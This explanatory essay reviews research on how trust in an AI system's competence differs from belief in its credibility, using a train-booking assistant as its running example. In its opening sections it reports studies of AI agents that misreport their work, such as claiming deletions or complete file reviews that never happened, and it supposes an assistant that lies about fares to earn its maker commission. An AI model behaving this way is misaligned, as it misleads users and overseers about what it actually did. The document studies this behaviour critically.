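# Trust in an AI system's competence and belief in its credibility

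## Trusting a machine to do something and believing what it says

Trust in an AI system can rest on the belief that it is able to do a task, which is trust in its competence, or that what it tells its user is true, which is belief in its credibility. An assistant that books train tickets needs both. Suppose a traveller asks one for a seat on tomorrow's 8.15 to London, and a minute later it reports that it has booked the seat. The traveller can doubt the assistant's competence, because the railway's website is awkward and the assistant may have picked the wrong day or got stuck at the payment page. The traveller can also doubt its credibility and wonder whether the report is true.

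People often don't need to separate trust in an assistant's competence from belief in what it says, because the assistant books the train seat and says so. But if the booking fails at the payment page, an assistant that reports the failure has done the job badly and told the truth, while one that reports success leaves the traveller to arrive at the station without a ticket.

AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps and report on what they have done, sometimes make false reports of this kind. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of such agents, describes one whose task was to clear out an email account. It used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of agents' failures. In 679 of those accounts, or 10.3 per cent, the agent had misreported its actions.

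Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents accurately report how much of a task they have done. They gave agents built on twelve large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, sets of files to review, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap; in the rest, the agent admitted it. The test was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough for the file to count as opened. But a skipped file is easier to overlook than a missing ticket, and these figures cannot be used to estimate how often a booking assistant would invent a reservation.

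### Trust and reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on a person or a system when the outcome is uncertain and one could be let down. The traveller who hands over card details, closes the laptop and arranges a meeting around the 8.15 trusts the booking assistant in this sense, and could lose the fare and miss the meeting if it fails. The idea of trust as a willingness comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. The definition is meant for parties that seem to act with a will of their own, and it is debatable whether a booking assistant does.

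*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when things are uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An attitude is a step short of a willingness. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

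Reliance is the behaviour at the end of that sequence. The traveller relies on the assistant by letting it make the booking, or by walking to the platform it reports without checking. People can trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation but don't engage it because they have no time, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A traveller already standing at a ticket machine is in a similar position. People can also rely on a system they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues observe that a lack of alternatives can make people cooperate with someone they distrust, and a traveller whose station has no ticket office may use the assistant despite some misgivings.

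A person can also believe a report without acting on it. In *Credibility*, a multidisciplinary review, Rieh and Danielson (2007) point out that finding a source credible may or may not lead to trusting behaviour. The traveller may well believe the assistant and still look for the railway's confirmation email, because missing the train would mean losing a day. A researcher can learn from the log of bookings how often people relied on the assistant, but needs other evidence to learn what they believed.

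### Competence as a fact and as a belief

Competence, or ability, is the knowledge and skill to do a given task. Being competent at one task does not guarantee competence at another. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee whom others trust with technical analysis but would not send to meet an important customer. Similarly, a booking assistant may handle single tickets well and refunds badly.

An AI system's "competence" can mean how well it performs or how well a user believes it performs. Someone could measure the performance of an assistant that books travel by giving it a hundred requests and counting the correct tickets, without consulting any travellers. A traveller's belief about the assistant may come from past trips, a friend's story or the fluency of the assistant's sentences. A new version of the software can change the assistant's performance overnight without changing that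 belief.

Lee and See drew a diagram that plots a user's trust against the automation's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust) and falls short of it below (distrust). If the assistant gets 70 of the hundred tickets right and the traveller would rely on it to get to a job interview, the traveller overtrusts it. If an update then raises the count to 95 but the traveller, after one bad trip, still buys tickets at the counter, the traveller distrusts it. The comparison requires separate measures of the assistant's capability and the traveller's belief about that capability, so a study that calls both "competence" invites confusion.

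### Credibility and the two senses of trustworthiness

Credibility is how far a person judges a source or a piece of information to be worth believing. In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an early attempt to settle the terms for computers, Tseng and Fogg (1999) stress that credibility is a perceived quality, not a property of the source itself. On this view, the booking assistant's credibility depends on who is judging it. It has credibility with this traveller, but perhaps much less with the traveller's sister, who once ended up on the platform without a ticket. An engineer can measure how often the assistant's reports are true, as Smyth and colleagues did for file reviews, but that does not measure its credibility.

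Tseng and Fogg do not quite keep to their own rule. They call it a "gullibility error" when users perceive a product as credible although it is not, which only makes sense if a product can lack credibility whatever its users think. Here "credible" has to mean deserving of belief. People often switch between these meanings in ordinary speech and in a fair amount of research.

Source credibility is the believability of the speaker, organisation or system behind a message, while message credibility is the believability of a particular piece of content, whoever produced it. The traveller may find the assistant believable in general but doubt one report, such as one of a confirmed seat on a day when no trains run. According to Rieh and Danielson, people expect believable messages from believable sources and also take a believable message as a sign of a believable source. McKnight and Kacmar (2007),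 in *Factors and Effects of Information Credibility*, separate trust in the people behind a website from the believability of the information on it. By the same reasoning, the traveller could trust the company that makes the assistant and still doubt the report about the seat.

English speakers say "trust" both for depending on an assistant ("I trust it to get me a seat") and for believing it ("I trust what it told me"), which makes the two harder to tell apart. Rieh and Danielson, following Tseng and Fogg, would treat phrases like "trust the information" as references to credibility and keep "trust" for dependability.

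The word "trustworthiness" causes even more confusion. In its wide sense, it covers all the qualities that give reason to trust someone or something. Mayer and colleagues sort these into ability, benevolence (meaning well towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts, such as telling the truth). Researchers still use this division. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) applies it to an AI assistant built into an online platform. For the booking assistant, ability would mean getting the right ticket, benevolence would mean choosing the fare that suits the traveller over the one that earns the assistant's maker a commission, and integrity would mean reporting a failed payment as failed.

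Credibility researchers use "trustworthiness" more narrowly, to mean honesty and lack of bias. In their studies of persuasion at Yale, the psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues report that the three psychologists assessed trustworthiness by whether a speaker had a motive to lie. An honest assistant that cannot use the payment page is trustworthy in this narrow sense, but the traveller has little reason to trust it, in the wide sense, with a booking. The diagram by Lee and See adds to the confusion because its axis for the automation's capability, which the narrow sense leaves out, is also labelled "trustworthiness".

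A motive to lie is hard to look for in software. Smyth and colleagues therefore infer nothing about intent and count a report as an overclaim whenever the agent's own records contradict it. A machine can also be biased without having a motive. Tseng and Fogg imagine an information kiosk that lists only restaurants that pay its owner a fee. Travellers who discover this will believe the kiosk less, whether or not it intended to mislead them.

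### Where the two ideas overlap

Competence and credibility each concern both what a machine does and what it says, because their definitions overlap. Tseng and Fogg report that the vast majority of researchers count expertise as one of the two key components of credibility, and they define expertise as being knowledgeable, experienced and competent. Mayer and colleagues, who start from trust, treat the Yale group's "expertise" as much the same thing as their own "ability". So the traveller's belief that the assistant is competent both raises its credibility and strengthens the case for giving it the task.

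The overlap between competence and credibility makes them hard to measure separately. Suppose a questionnaire for travellers has the item "this assistant is capable" on its competence scale and "this assistant is knowledgeable" on its credibility scale. Scores on the two scales will probably rise and fall together, and the researcher will not know whether travellers fail to distinguish the two ideas or the items are too similar to show that they do.

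The two also overlap in substance, because reporting is itself something a system can do well or badly. The assistant might fill in every field correctly but, after the bank declines the card, misread the next page as a confirmation. Its report would be false but not dishonest. A traveller who then stopped believing its reports would have lost faith in its ability to tell whether a booking went through. In an older example from Tseng and Fogg, a spell-checker reports no misspelled words, the user later finds one, and the program loses credibility, although the failure was in its spell-checking. They also remark that a computer reporting on its own state, such as its remaining battery life, raises the question of whether it is competent to give accurate information about itself.

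Honesty is the part of credibility that competence does not include. If the assistant booked a more expensive train to earn its maker a commission, then reported that no cheaper seat was left, the traveller could complain of dishonesty but not of a lack of skill. Mayer and colleagues argued that ability, benevolence and integrity are related but can vary independently, using the example of a mentor who has high integrity but lacks the knowledge to help. Their example shows that the distinction makes sense, but only evidence about users can show whether people draw it when they use AI systems or answer every question from one overall impression.

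"Believability" has another meaning in animation and drama, where a believable character must give the illusion of life but need not be honest or reliable. Joseph Bates (1994) brought this meaning into AI research. Demeure, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud (2012), in *How is Believability of Virtual Agent Related to Warmth, Competence, Personification*, asked 104 volunteers to judge videos of an animated assistant reacting to a user's defeat at cards. Ratings of its believability rose and fell with ratings of its competence and warmth, so this meaning is partly related to the others. But an animated booking clerk can be lifelike and still report a seat that does not exist, and credibility concerns whether the traveller believes that report.

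Research on trust in machines developed around the automation used by pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, while research on credibility began with speakers and later covered news media and websites. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that the models made for automation may not be enough for chatbots, because users' trust in chatbots comes from their conversational form as well as their demonstrated competence. The evidence on whether users separate competence from credibility comes from questionnaires, experiments, surveys and studies of how people use these systems when left to themselves.

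## How research on speakers, news and websites defined credibility

Aristotle thought that speakers persuade partly through their character, or *ethos*, and Rieh and Danielson count this among the first attempts to describe what researchers now call source credibility. Psychologists began to test the idea in experiments in the twentieth century. They studied speakers and article writers, and later researchers applied their definitions to newspapers, television, computers and websites. Because speakers and newspapers inform an audience but don't carry out tasks for it, researchers defined the competence part of credibility as knowledge of a subject. They rarely considered the ability to carry out a task, such as booking a train seat, until they turned to computers.

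### Speakers and writers

The psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether people are less ready to accept the same text when it comes from someone they distrust. Students in a history course at Yale first answered what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked them to rate the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, the senior experimenter came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets with four articles on topics of the day: the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas.

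Each article had a version for and a version against, and carried a name that the researchers expected students either to trust or to distrust. For example, the article on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine ended with the name of either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, or *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. In the survey, 93.7 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3 per cent had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

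The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions, the last of them four weeks after the reading. When an article was attributed to a trusted source, opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases (changes towards it minus changes away from it). When the source was distrusted, the figure was 6.6 per cent. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, averaging 3.36 correct answers out of four per article for trusted sources and 3.26 for distrusted ones.

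The names also affected how students judged the text. Among those who already agreed with an article's position, 71.7 per cent thought the facts justified its conclusion when it carried a trusted name, compared with 51.2 per cent when it carried a distrusted one. Among the other students, the figures were 50.0 and 36.7 per cent. Message credibility depended on source credibility even when the wording was identical, though the students' own opinions made about as much difference as the names did.

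Four weeks later, the two kinds of source had about the same effect. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. To explain this "sleeper effect", Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer spontaneously connected them with *Pravda* or the other distrusted names. Later researchers questioned whether agreement with a distrusted source really grows. In their studies, the gap closed mainly because agreement with the trusted source fell.

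The experiment cannot show whether students responded to a source's perceived knowledge, its perceived honesty, or both. Oppenheimer knew a great deal about atomic physics and had no obvious reason to lie about submarines, while American students in 1951 could doubt both the knowledge and the honesty of *Pravda*. The only measure of credibility was a rating of trustworthiness, which students could take to mean either quality or both. The experiment also had no neutral source, so the gap could come from belief in the trusted sources, rejection of the distrusted ones, or a mixture.

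The articles on cinemas suggest that the missing distinction may have mattered. Some carried the name of *Fortune* magazine, which 89.2 per cent of the students trusted, and others carried the name of a film-gossip columnist, whom 21.2 per cent trusted. But net opinion change was slightly higher with the columnist's name, at 16.7 per cent against 12.9 per cent for *Fortune*. Perhaps students thought that a film columnist would know about cinemas, whatever they thought of her honesty. The difference may also have been due to chance, since each name had about thirty readers.

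Two years later, Hovland, Janis and Kelley drew the distinction between expertise and trustworthiness in their book *Communication and Persuasion* (1953). They defined expertise as the extent to which the audience sees a speaker as a source of valid statements, and trustworthiness as the audience's confidence that the speaker means to pass on the statements he or she considers most valid. Credibility researchers have used this narrow sense of trustworthiness since. A speaker can lack either quality while having the other. For example, an economist paid by a company may know the market but mislead investors about it, and a sincere neighbour may pass on a worthless tip.

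Expertise in this sense is the ability to make correct statements. A surgeon who describes an operation correctly has this expertise, even if their hands are unsteady. A patient may believe the whole description and still want another surgeon to operate.

How much expertise a source needs also depends on the question. Rieh and Danielson describe Patrick Wilson's (1983) distinction between the ordinary competence people assume in friends and neighbours and the special competence they look for in an expert. A friend's word is enough to establish that a café has closed, but the same friend, though just as honest, may have no influence on a question of tax law.

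In the following decades, researchers proposed further components of credibility, among them goodwill and dynamism, which covers a speaker's animation and showmanship. Many of them collected words that might describe a credible source, had people rate sources on those words, and applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. Rieh and Danielson think this method produced much of the disagreement over components. The groups depend on which words researchers include, and each researcher names the groups by judgement, so it is often unclear whether one researcher's "expertness" is the same as another's "competence". The groups also depend on the kind of source. Dynamism looked like a component of credibility when researchers studied public speakers, but less so when they studied printed news.

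It is also hard to tell whether a quality is part of credibility or only a cause of it. A lively delivery may make people believe a speaker without being part of believability itself, and the same could be true of expertise. *Factors and Effects of Information Credibility* defines the credibility of a website's information as believability alone, leaving out expertise and other proposed dimensions such as safety and depth. Under that definition, a user's belief that a source is competent is one possible reason for believing it, and a researcher can measure how much that reason contributes, whereas the Yale definition already includes the belief in credibility.

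### News media

For several decades, the best-known measure of the credibility of news media was a single survey question that Roper Research Associates asked for the Television Information Office. The pollsters had people imagine conflicting reports of the same story from radio, television, magazines and a newspaper, and asked "which of the four versions would you be most inclined to believe?"

Rieh and Danielson object that researchers can learn little from the answers about why people find one medium more credible than another, or how they reach that judgement. A person could choose television because film seems hard to fake, which concerns honesty, or because the networks employ more reporters, which concerns competence. Someone who doesn't much believe any of the four media will still name one. People may also not be comparing the media on a single quality, since Newhagen and Nass (1989)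 showed that people judge newspapers and television by different criteria.

Researchers therefore replaced the question with lists of items. Gaziano and McGrath developed a twelve-item scale in *Measuring the Concept of Credibility* (1986). Several items concern whether the news is fair, unbiased, accurate and factual, whether it tells the whole story, and whether it separates fact from opinion. Others concern conduct towards the public, such as respecting people's privacy, looking after readers' interests and caring about the community. Only one item, whether a newspaper has well-trained reporters, directly concerns skill.

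Meyer, in *Defining and Measuring Credibility of Newspapers* (1988), cut the list of credibility items to five: fair, unbiased, accurate, tells the whole story and can be trusted. He treated a newspaper's ties to its community separately, because readers may feel that a local paper is on their side and still doubt its stories. His shorter list comes closer to measuring believability, but it does not separate competence from honesty. A reader who rates a paper as inaccurate may think its reporters are careless or dishonest. The last item also makes trust part of credibility, so researchers cannot use the scale to test whether readers distinguish the two.

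Kohring and Matthes, in *Trust in News Media* (2007), started from trust instead. Their questionnaire measures trust in four things: the selection of topics, the selection of facts, the accuracy of descriptions and journalists' assessments of events. A judgement of accuracy can miss the first two. A newspaper could print only true sentences and still ignore a scandal at the town hall, and a reader who believed every sentence would have good reason not to depend on it for local news. An AI agent that describes the files it has read without mentioning those it skipped creates the same problem, even if everything it says about them is true.

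Fawzi, Steindl and colleagues (2021) later reviewed research in English and German and tried to settle the terms in *Concepts, causes and consequences of trust in news media*. They define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the media, expecting that the media will perform satisfactorily for that person or in line with society's norms. They define credibility more narrowly, as a judgement of how accurate media content seems at a given time. Trust, however, concerns a future that the person can neither know nor control. A reader can find this morning's election report credible, but trusting the newspaper means depending on it for tomorrow's report.

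The contrast between present and future suits message credibility well but source credibility less well, because an opinion about a source is also an expectation about what will come from it. The Yale students rated Oppenheimer five days before they saw an article with his name on it, and the rating mattered because they applied it to the new article. Vulnerability may therefore be a better way to distinguish trust from credibility. A reader can find a newspaper credible with nothing at stake, but on this definition can trust it only by accepting the risk of being let down.

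Fawzi and colleagues could not test the distinction between trust and credibility with the studies they reviewed, because researchers had often used the two words interchangeably. They counted studies of credibility as evidence about trust because many scholars treat one as an indicator of the other. Some of their findings show that these judgements vary with the person making them. People who trust other people in general tend to trust the news media and rate them as credible, while people inclined to believe in conspiracies tend to trust the media less. Most of the data come from surveys taken at a single time, which cannot establish cause and effect.

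The review also describes two kinds of theory about where trust in the media comes from. In cultural theories, it comes from upbringing and trust between people, while in institutional theories it comes from how well the media do their job. Better reporting would be the main way to win trust only if the institutional theories are right.

### Computers

Research on computers examined a source that carries out work as well as providing information. Tseng and Fogg's *Credibility and Computing Technology* applied the Yale group's two components of credibility, expertise and trustworthiness, to computer products.

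*What Makes a Website Credible?* (Fogg, 2003), a set of slides for designers, puts a plus sign between trustworthiness and expertise, but the diagrams that follow show credibility failing when either is missing. The diagrams fit ordinary experience better than simple addition, which would let great honesty make up for ignorance. Few people would believe an honest adviser who knew nothing of the subject.

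Tseng and Fogg list seven kinds of situation in which a computer's credibility matters. In most of them, the computer supplies information to its user by storing knowledge, giving advice, taking measurements or running simulations. The battery and the spell-checker mentioned earlier are examples of two others, in which the computer reports on its own state or on work it has done.

The list also includes virtual environments, where credibility instead means believability in the sense used for drama and animation. Tseng and Fogg write that a fanciful arcade game can be highly credible if its world is internally consistent.

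In Tseng and Fogg's view, credibility does not always matter. Drivers form no opinion of the computer that controls fuel injection because they are unaware of it. People who use a pocket calculator do not consider that it might be biased or incompetent. Someone idly browsing the web has no stake in what a page says, and in a video conference the computer only transmits other people's words. The calculator is arguably the most credible computer of all, since its users accept every answer. Tseng and Fogg seem to mean that credibility matters only when users can imagine that the machine might be wrong or biased.

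They also sort credibility into four types, according to where a person's belief comes from:

- Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions. People assume that friends tell the truth and that car salesmen may not.
- Reputed credibility comes from third parties, as when a consumer magazine tests tax software and reports that it is accurate.
- Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, for example of a web page's design or the solid feel of a handheld device.
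- Experienced credibility comes from first-hand use over time. Runners may learn in this way that a heart-rate monitor is accurate.

A traveller could believe the booking assistant because computers seem good at timetables, because a friend recommended it, because it writes fluently, or because its last ten reports were true. Only the last ground involves any checking by the traveller. Each of these four types can support a belief in the assistant's expertise, its honesty or both. Rieh and Danielson report that Liu (2004) added two more types in a study of students on the web, who gave more credence to information that they could verify from other sources and to information that cost money.

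The evidence for the four types was uneven when Tseng and Fogg wrote. Many authors had claimed that people are in awe of computers, but the studies that tested this found that people rated computers as no more credible than human experts, and sometimes as less credible. Reputation had firmer support. In one experiment, people found the same technology more credible when it was labelled "specialist" than when it was labelled "generalist". As for appearance, a study of online banking found that cool colours and a balanced layout made an interface seem more trustworthy, at least in the laboratory.

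Credibility also changes with use. According to Tseng and Fogg, a computer that has lost credibility can regain it by giving good information for some time, or by repeating the same error until users learn to allow for it. The second way fits the idea of believability less well. The owner of a clock that always runs five minutes fast can rely on it because the error is predictable, without believing the time it shows.

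Users can make the gullibility error, believing a product that does not deserve it, or the incredulity error, rejecting a product that could have helped. Tseng and Fogg expect gullibility mainly from people who know little about the subject or face an unfamiliar problem, and incredulity from experts. They also point out that schools and libraries teach people to be less gullible, but nobody outside the industry works to make them less incredulous. The two errors resemble the overtrust and distrust that Lee and See plotted for automation, but concern what people believe rather than what they expect a machine to be able to do.

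Tseng and Fogg use the word "trust" only for dependability. Rieh and Danielson quote them defining it as a positive belief about how reliable and dependable a person, object or process is. In his slides, Fogg lists "accept the advice" as one of the phrases that refer to credibility rather than trust.

This division differs in two ways from the one researchers on organisations made. First, trust here is a belief about a machine, and it is much closer to a belief in the machine's competence than to the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues described. Second, accepting advice can involve reliance more than belief. For example, a driver with no time to look at a map may follow a navigation system despite serious doubts.

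Usefulness is also distinct from credibility. Rieh and Danielson describe a study by Olaisen (1990) in which employees at Finnish banking companies rated electronic information high for relevance and value but low for credibility.

### Websites

The web made credibility harder to judge. Newspapers and publishers had editors who checked material before it appeared, but anyone could put up a website, often without making clear who was behind it. Fogg directed a research group at Stanford University that studied how people judged whether websites were credible.

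The group first surveyed people online, in 1999 and 2002, asking how each of about fifty features of a website, such as a contact telephone number or a pop-up advertisement, would affect its credibility. Fogg reports 1,409 and 1,649 respondents, more than half of them in Finland and most of the others in the United States. In 2002, awards, citations and credentials impressed people less than in 1999, and pop-up advertisements annoyed them more. But respondents judged the features from descriptions, and might not have noticed them on a real page.

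The group's next study, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), used a hundred live websites. It recruited 2,684 people through charities, which received five dollars for each person who completed the study. Each participant visited two sites on the same kind of subject, such as health or travel, decided which was more credible, and could then comment on both. Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a third settled their disagreements. One comment could count under several topics.

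| Topic of comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| Company's motive | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name and reputation | 14.1% |
| Bias | 11.6% |
| Past experience with the site | 4.6% |
| Result of a test by the participant | 3.6% |

In a study by Fogg and colleagues, people commenting on the credibility of websites mentioned appearance more than three times as often as accuracy. One man preferred a site in a soothing green to its rival in a "jarring purple", though he admitted this was superficial. Design came up most often for finance sites, in 54.6 per cent of comments, compared with 41.8 per cent for health sites and 39.6 per cent for news sites. The researchers had hoped people would use more rigorous methods to judge credibility.

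The figure of 46.1 per cent is a share of comments, which were optional, although the study's summary presents it as the share of consumers who judged sites partly by their looks. It also does not show that design decided the ranking, because participants may have mentioned what was easiest to put into words, and a professional design can itself be a sign that an organisation has money and takes care.

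Some comments separated the components of credibility. One participant wrote that a site looked more professional than its competitor but was probably more biased. Comments on motive and bias concern honesty, and comments on accuracy are closer to expertise, although a site can be inaccurate either because its operators are dishonest or because they lack expertise. Since participants chose their own topics, the share of comments on each topic shows only what came to mind, not whether people who doubted a company's motives also doubted its knowledge.

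The results also clashed with a telephone poll of 1,500 American internet users, published in April 2002, in which people described a privacy policy as vital to a site's credibility. In the Stanford study, less than 1 per cent of comments mentioned one. To explain the difference, Fogg proposed in a short 2003 paper, *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, that a feature affects credibility only if users notice it (prominence) and then judge it to be good or bad (interpretation). Fogg wrote the effect as the product of the two, so a feature that nobody notices has no effect, however highly people would value it. The poll had asked only for interpretations, since the interviewer brought up the privacy policy, whereas hardly anyone noticed it on live sites.

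The theory also explains a student's 1999 experiment, in which typing errors hurt a page's credibility more the more urgently readers needed the information. Fogg argued that readers with more at stake look harder and so notice more mistakes. But he fitted the theory to results he already had, and it can explain almost any disagreement between two studies unless someone separately measures what people notice. Comments are a weak measure of this, because people do not write down everything they notice.

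People with more knowledge seem to judge differently. In a parallel study, eight health experts and seven finance experts assessed the same sites in their fields. They cared far less about appearance than the ordinary participants, and more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information. Fifteen people are too few for precise comparisons, but other work suggests something similar. In Rieh's studies of web searching, which Rieh and Danielson summarise, people judged the quality of information mainly by its source, and gave more credence to universities and government bodies.

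The participants in the Stanford study also had little occasion to find out what a site could do. They compared two sites to benefit a charity and did not have to buy a ticket, move their savings or follow medical advice. That may be why so few of them mentioned a test or past experience in their comments. Someone who had booked a train through one of the travel sites would probably have cared more about whether the booking worked.

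## How research on automation and interface agents defined trust

Engineers and psychologists who studied the operators of processing plants from the 1980s onwards based their idea of trust on the operator's decision to leave equipment, such as a pump, to an automatic controller or run it by hand. Operators soon find out whether they made the right choice. The researchers asked what people expected a machine to do, and much less often whether people believed what it reported.

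### Control rooms and cockpits

Accidents motivated the research. Lee and See begin their review with pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned, after which the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. By contrast, some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse".

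To prevent both, engineers wanted operators' trust to match the machine's abilities. Defining trust as a belief about performance suited this purpose because they could check that belief against the machine's record. They had no similar test for a belief in a machine's honesty, and little reason to want one, since a machine such as a pump controller has no motive to mislead.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed seven attributes of trust in 1988, with military command systems in mind. Sheridan (2019) sorted them into two groups in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*. Reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and "explication of intent" are properties of the machine, while familiarity and dependence concern the user's relation to it. Only explication of intent, which means telling the user what the machine will do next, clearly involves a statement that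 could be true or false.

Bonnie Muir's doctoral research at Toronto, published in 1987 and 1994, started the experimental work on trust in automation. Muir took her ideas from research on trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber (1983) had described trust partly as an expectation of technically competent performance, and partly as an expectation that others will put one's interests before their own. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), who studied close relationships, thought that trust starts with predictability, when a partner's particular actions become easy to foresee. It then moves to dependability, a quality of the partner as a whole, and finally to faith, which goes beyond the evidence. Muir predicted that trust in a machine would develop in the same order.

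*Trust in Automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) tested Muir's model with operators who ran a simulated plant and could intervene when they doubted the automation. Their ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. This is the best evidence that the engineers' definition matched what operators meant by trust. But an operator running a pump has few grounds other than competence for judging the automation, so the result may not hold for a machine that gives advice or explanations.

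The stages came in a different order, with faith mattering early, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See explain that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for, so they had grounds for faith before they had seen it do anything. New users of a booking assistant are in a similar position, since they read the maker's promises before they book their first ticket.

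Muir and Moray also examined whether distrust spreads from one part of a plant to another. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review written for Europe's air traffic organisation, report that a pump's faulty display lowered operators' trust in the same pump's control system, which worked well. The distrust did not spread to similar pumps that were independent of it. Operators' doubts about the information a pump displayed therefore affected their belief in what that pump could do.

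Air traffic controllers often don't speak of trust. Kelly and colleagues looked at reports on a British system that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close, and found that none of the reports used the word. They instead discussed issues such as "nuisance alerts", which are technically correct but useless, for example because the controller has already acted, so a controller could believe every such alert and still want the system switched off.

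### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See compared many earlier definitions of trust to arrive at their own, which centres on a person's goals. One of the earlier definitions, by the psychologist Julian Rotter (1967), was much closer to credibility. He defined trust as the expectation that "the word, promise or written communication of another can be relied upon". Under Lee and See's definition, a false statement matters only if it gets in the way of the person's goals. For example, a booking assistant that gets the right seat but gives a false reason for choosing that train has still done what the traveller wanted.

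Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base their trust, which they take from earlier work by Lee and Moray (1992):

- Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. For the booking assistant, it is the share of tickets that turn out right.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation. The traveller might know that the assistant checks for a confirmation number before it reports a booking.
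- Purpose is why the designers made the automation, and whether people are using it for that. An assistant designed for train journeys may be a poor choice for ferries.

People also infer one basis for trust from another. An operator who has watched a controller for a month may guess how it works, and one who knows how it works can estimate how it will perform in new conditions. Trust declines when these inferences conflict with each other or with what people observe. It is also more fragile when it has only one basis, so someone who knows only a travel assistant's record may stop trusting it after one bad trip.

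Lee and See then sort other researchers' terms under these three headings, and the terms related to honesty fall under two of them. They put Mayer and colleagues' term "integrity" under process, because a person of integrity acts consistently on principles, much as a machine follows its algorithms. They put the Yale psychologists' "motive to lie" under purpose, because it concerns intentions. They have no separate heading for whether the machine's statements are true.

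Calibration is the match between trust and capability that Lee and See plotted on their diagram. They trace the term to Muir and add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. It is poor if the assistant's success rate rises from 60 to 95 per cent but the traveller's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. For example, a traveller might trust the assistant with bookings but not refunds, or might not trust it on the day after an update.

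Specificity makes it possible to include credibility in the engineers' account. If reporting counts as one of the machine's functions, a traveller can trust the assistant to book a seat without trusting it to say whether it has done so, and can be right or wrong about each. This accounts for the accuracy of reports, but it still treats a false report as just another malfunction.

### From integrity to reliability

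*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* was about people at work, such as an employee deciding how far to trust a manager. According to Lee and See, its definition of trust had become the most widely used. Its concept of integrity is broad enough to include truthfulness. Mayer and colleagues thought people judge integrity by the consistency of someone's past actions, by what others say about them, by their sense of justice, and by whether their actions match their words. An AI agent that reports finishing work it has not done fails the last of these criteria.

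McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a Specific Technology*, adapted this kind of model to software. They argued that software has no will or moral agency, so users cannot sensibly expect it to care about them or keep to principles. Users can expect it to have the features they need (functionality), to work consistently without failing (reliability) and to offer adequate help, for instance through a help menu (helpfulness). The terms used for people, automation and software correspond roughly as follows.

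| Trust in people | Trust in automation | Trust in software | Question about the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Functionality | Can it book the ticket? |
| Integrity | Process | Reliability | Does it work the same way every time? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Helpfulness | Does it give help when the traveller is stuck? |

The substitution makes sense for a spreadsheet, the kind of program McKnight and colleagues had in mind. People don't wonder whether a spreadsheet is sincere, so their answers to a question about its sincerity would mostly reflect confusion.

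It works less well for a booking assistant, because an assistant can be consistent without being truthful, and vice versa. An assistant that reports "seat confirmed" after every attempt, including the failed ones, is perfectly consistent. Another may often get stuck on the payment page but always say so, which makes it unreliable but truthful. One could extend reliability to cover the assistant's reports, requiring them to be nearly always true, which would solve most of the problem but not all of it.

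Suppose two assistants each misstate the cheapest fare on 5 trips out of 100. The first assistant's fares are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while the second's mistakes always favour the ticket that pays its maker a commission. They would score the same on a simple measure of reliability, but a traveller who noticed the pattern would treat them differently. The second assistant's mistakes are a reason to doubt it on hotels too, at least where a hotel might also pay commission, while the first's give no particular reason to. Judgements of honesty help people predict where the next false statement will come, and a single reliability figure doesn't include that information.

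Helpfulness similarly changes the meaning of benevolence, because a program can have an excellent help menu and still steer its users towards whatever benefits its maker.

### Maes and the interface agents

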